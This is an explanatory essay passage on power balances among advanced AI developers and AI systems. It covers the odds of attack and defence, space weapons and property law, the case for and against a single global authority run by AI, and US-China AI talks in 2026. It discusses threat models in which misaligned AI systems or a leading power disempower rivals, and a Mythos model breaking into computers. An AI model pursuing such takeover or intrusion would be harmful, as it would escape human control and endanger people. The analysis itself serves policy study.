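In one example, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the follower is 15 days behind. The follower's defence is ready on about day 18, and the chance that only one power survives is 0.3 per cent. In another, an attack takes 6 days, a defence still takes 3, and the lag is 60 days. The leader then almost certainly wins, because it attacks long before the follower's system exists.

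Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker to prepare than defences. They draw on research into cyberwarfare, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. To see how much investment this could take, suppose a computer system has 100 flaws. The attacker and defender are equally likely to find any given flaw, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

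| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

The defender becomes reasonably safe only when it can find nearly everything. Very capable AI might make this possible, but until then the attacker would have a large advantage. The calculation exaggerates the danger to a great power, though, because an attack in the model has to permanently disempower a rival, and breaking into one system achieves far less than that.

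The leader's advantage also depends on how fast AI systems improve. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, the leader's advantage depends on how long it takes for capability to double:

| Time to double | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

If each improvement requires months of training on scarce chips, a three-month lead is not worth much. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would also stay constant unless capability doubled faster as systems improved. Even a large lead takes time to turn into control. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips could take years, and by then the follower would have caught up with the leader's present abilities. To gain control, a leader in a close race would therefore probably have to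 sabotage its rivals' computers, which the rivals have good reason to protect heavily.

A larger number of rivals also makes it harder for one power to dominate. If a leader has an 80 per cent chance of defeating any one rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 33 per cent chance of defeating all five of five rivals. The rivals could improve their chances further by defending one another, unless the leader won some of them over by offering a share of the gains. Several powers are therefore more likely to remain if the race is close and progress is gradual, but a sudden advance in one laboratory could still upset the balance.

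Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AI powers would probably be safer for people than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single system ruled, humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would share human values and could form alliances to protect people.

This argument requires the systems to succeed or fail independently. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of sharing our values, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does. If developers trained all 20 in the same way, so that any fault in one was in all of them, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become civilian casualties if the systems fought one another for a long time. Having several powers is therefore safer only if their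 differences seldom lead to war.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Very fast projectiles would favour an attacker in space, partly because a planet can't move out of the way. A one-kilogram object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light has as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. If an enemy launched it from 10 light years away, the defenders would see the launch only about 13 months before it arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have 37 days.

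The defender would have advantages too. The attacker would be aiming with information that was 10 years old at launch and more than 20 years old on arrival. By then the defender might have moved its fleets and hidden copies of its most important systems. Dust could also stop a projectile, since a single gram would hit it with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT. An attacker that wanted to use the star system rather than wreck it would have to slow down, which takes fuel and gives the defender more time.

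Destruction may therefore be much easier than conquest. That would deter agents that want more resources, because they would gain little from a ruined star system and might suffer the same fate themselves. It would do little to stop an agent that wanted to harm its rival or carry out a threat. Nobody has tested weapons like these, and physics does not settle whether defence will win in space, although some of the people Carlsmith met were confident that it will.

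Distance also makes enforcement by repetition less effective. If two powers are 100 light years apart, one that breaks an agreement will not feel the other's response for at least 200 years. A power that values each year 1 per cent less than the one before would give that penalty only 13 per cent of its weight. In the earlier example of cheating, the 2 units withheld would count as about 0.27, much less than the unit gained. The threat might still work between neighbouring stars, where the delay is a decade or two.

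### Who owns what in space?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming sovereignty over outer space or any celestial body, whether by use, occupation or any other means. Countries may explore and use space freely, and they are responsible for what their companies do there. The treaty doesn't specify whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the metal.

The United States passed a law in 2015 that allows its citizens to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. Both countries regard this as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty, much as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have led to international rules for sharing such resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

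Advanced AI would make the difference between claiming a place in space and taking its resources much less clear. A company that took apart an entire asteroid would own all of its material without claiming the asteroid itself. A ring of solar collectors could capture most of the Sun's light while its owner claimed only the collectors. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to pay due regard to one another's interests, but it gives later arrivals little protection. It has no court of its own, and a country can leave after a year's notice.

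A clearer law would have to settle how people acquire these resources. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse considers auctioning them, as governments do with radio frequencies. People treated the first serious proposal for a spectrum auction as a joke, but the first US auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. An auction of stars would favour those who were already rich. Moorhouse also imagines the United States giving every citizen an equal number of "star credits" and defending the stars they represent, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on national claims. The stars could also remain collectively owned, with people voting on how to use them.

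Each of these rules could prevent disputes between agents that prefer peace, but it would not stop a power that could take the stars by force.

### The case for a single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making body at the top is strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could stop arms races and races to expand, enforce property rights in space, limit how many copies digital minds make of themselves, and protect the weak from extortion. No rival would have a realistic chance of seizing everything, so a patient power would no longer have that reason to attack.

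Rivals might create such an authority together. Forethought describes a joint American and Chinese military force run by AI systems that both countries had designed to enforce their agreement. In the past, an international police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse hopes AI systems could be a better choice because both sides could inspect their motives and make them resistant to tampering.

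Suppose each country has 10 units of military strength and the joint force has 3. If the joint force always helps the victim, an attacker with 10 units faces 13. But a country that captured the force would have 13 units against its rival's 10. Strengthening the force would make it better at deterring attacks but also more valuable to capture. The plan therefore depends on designers being able to verify an AI system's goals, which they cannot yet do reliably.

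The two countries could also merge gradually. Members of the European Union handed over trade policy and competition rules, and many gave up their own currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Moorhouse cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. A joint project would remove much of the fear that a rival will develop it first. It would also put the most powerful technology in one place, so the partners would need to agree in advance on who could use it and for what.

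### No way out

A single authority could also make a mistake permanent. Moorhouse warns that one autocrat might impose narrow values on everyone, and that people would have nowhere else to go. He thinks even two separate systems would let people compare them, and would leave room for competition and moral trade.

Dividing power among several governments makes a total disaster much less likely, but it reduces the average harm only if people can escape a tyranny or the free governments can help them. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance per century of turning into a permanent tyranny. After 10,000 years, there is a 63 per cent chance that a single world government has done so. With ten independent governments of equal size, the chance that all ten have done so is only about 1 per cent, but on average 63 per cent of the world still lives under tyranny.

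If nobody can tamper with a jointly built system, it can't be corrected if its designers misunderstood their own values or wrote a bad agreement. The designers could allow changes that both countries approve, but then the stronger country might bully the weaker one into approving them.

A more limited authority might avoid some of these dangers. It could prevent decisive attacks and protect people who wanted to move, while leaving everything else to local governments. But its limits would have to hold as reliably as its power, because nobody outside it would be strong enough to enforce them.

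### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China, the two countries that would most need such an agreement, have only begun to talk about AI. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model, which can break into computer systems, alarmed officials in both countries.

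In September 2026, China and the United States held a dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as their first. After a summit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for one government to warn the other would be an AI agent that had broken into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its AI companies to report such incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*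 (2026).

After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described Xi's position more generally as a wish to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Monitoring would be difficult because an outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether a person made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

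The incident channel is a more realistic start, since both governments would lose if either mistook an accident for an attack. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and American policy aims to stay ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For the two countries to develop AI at the same pace, the United States would have to stop trying to stay ahead, and China would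 have to believe that it had stopped. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
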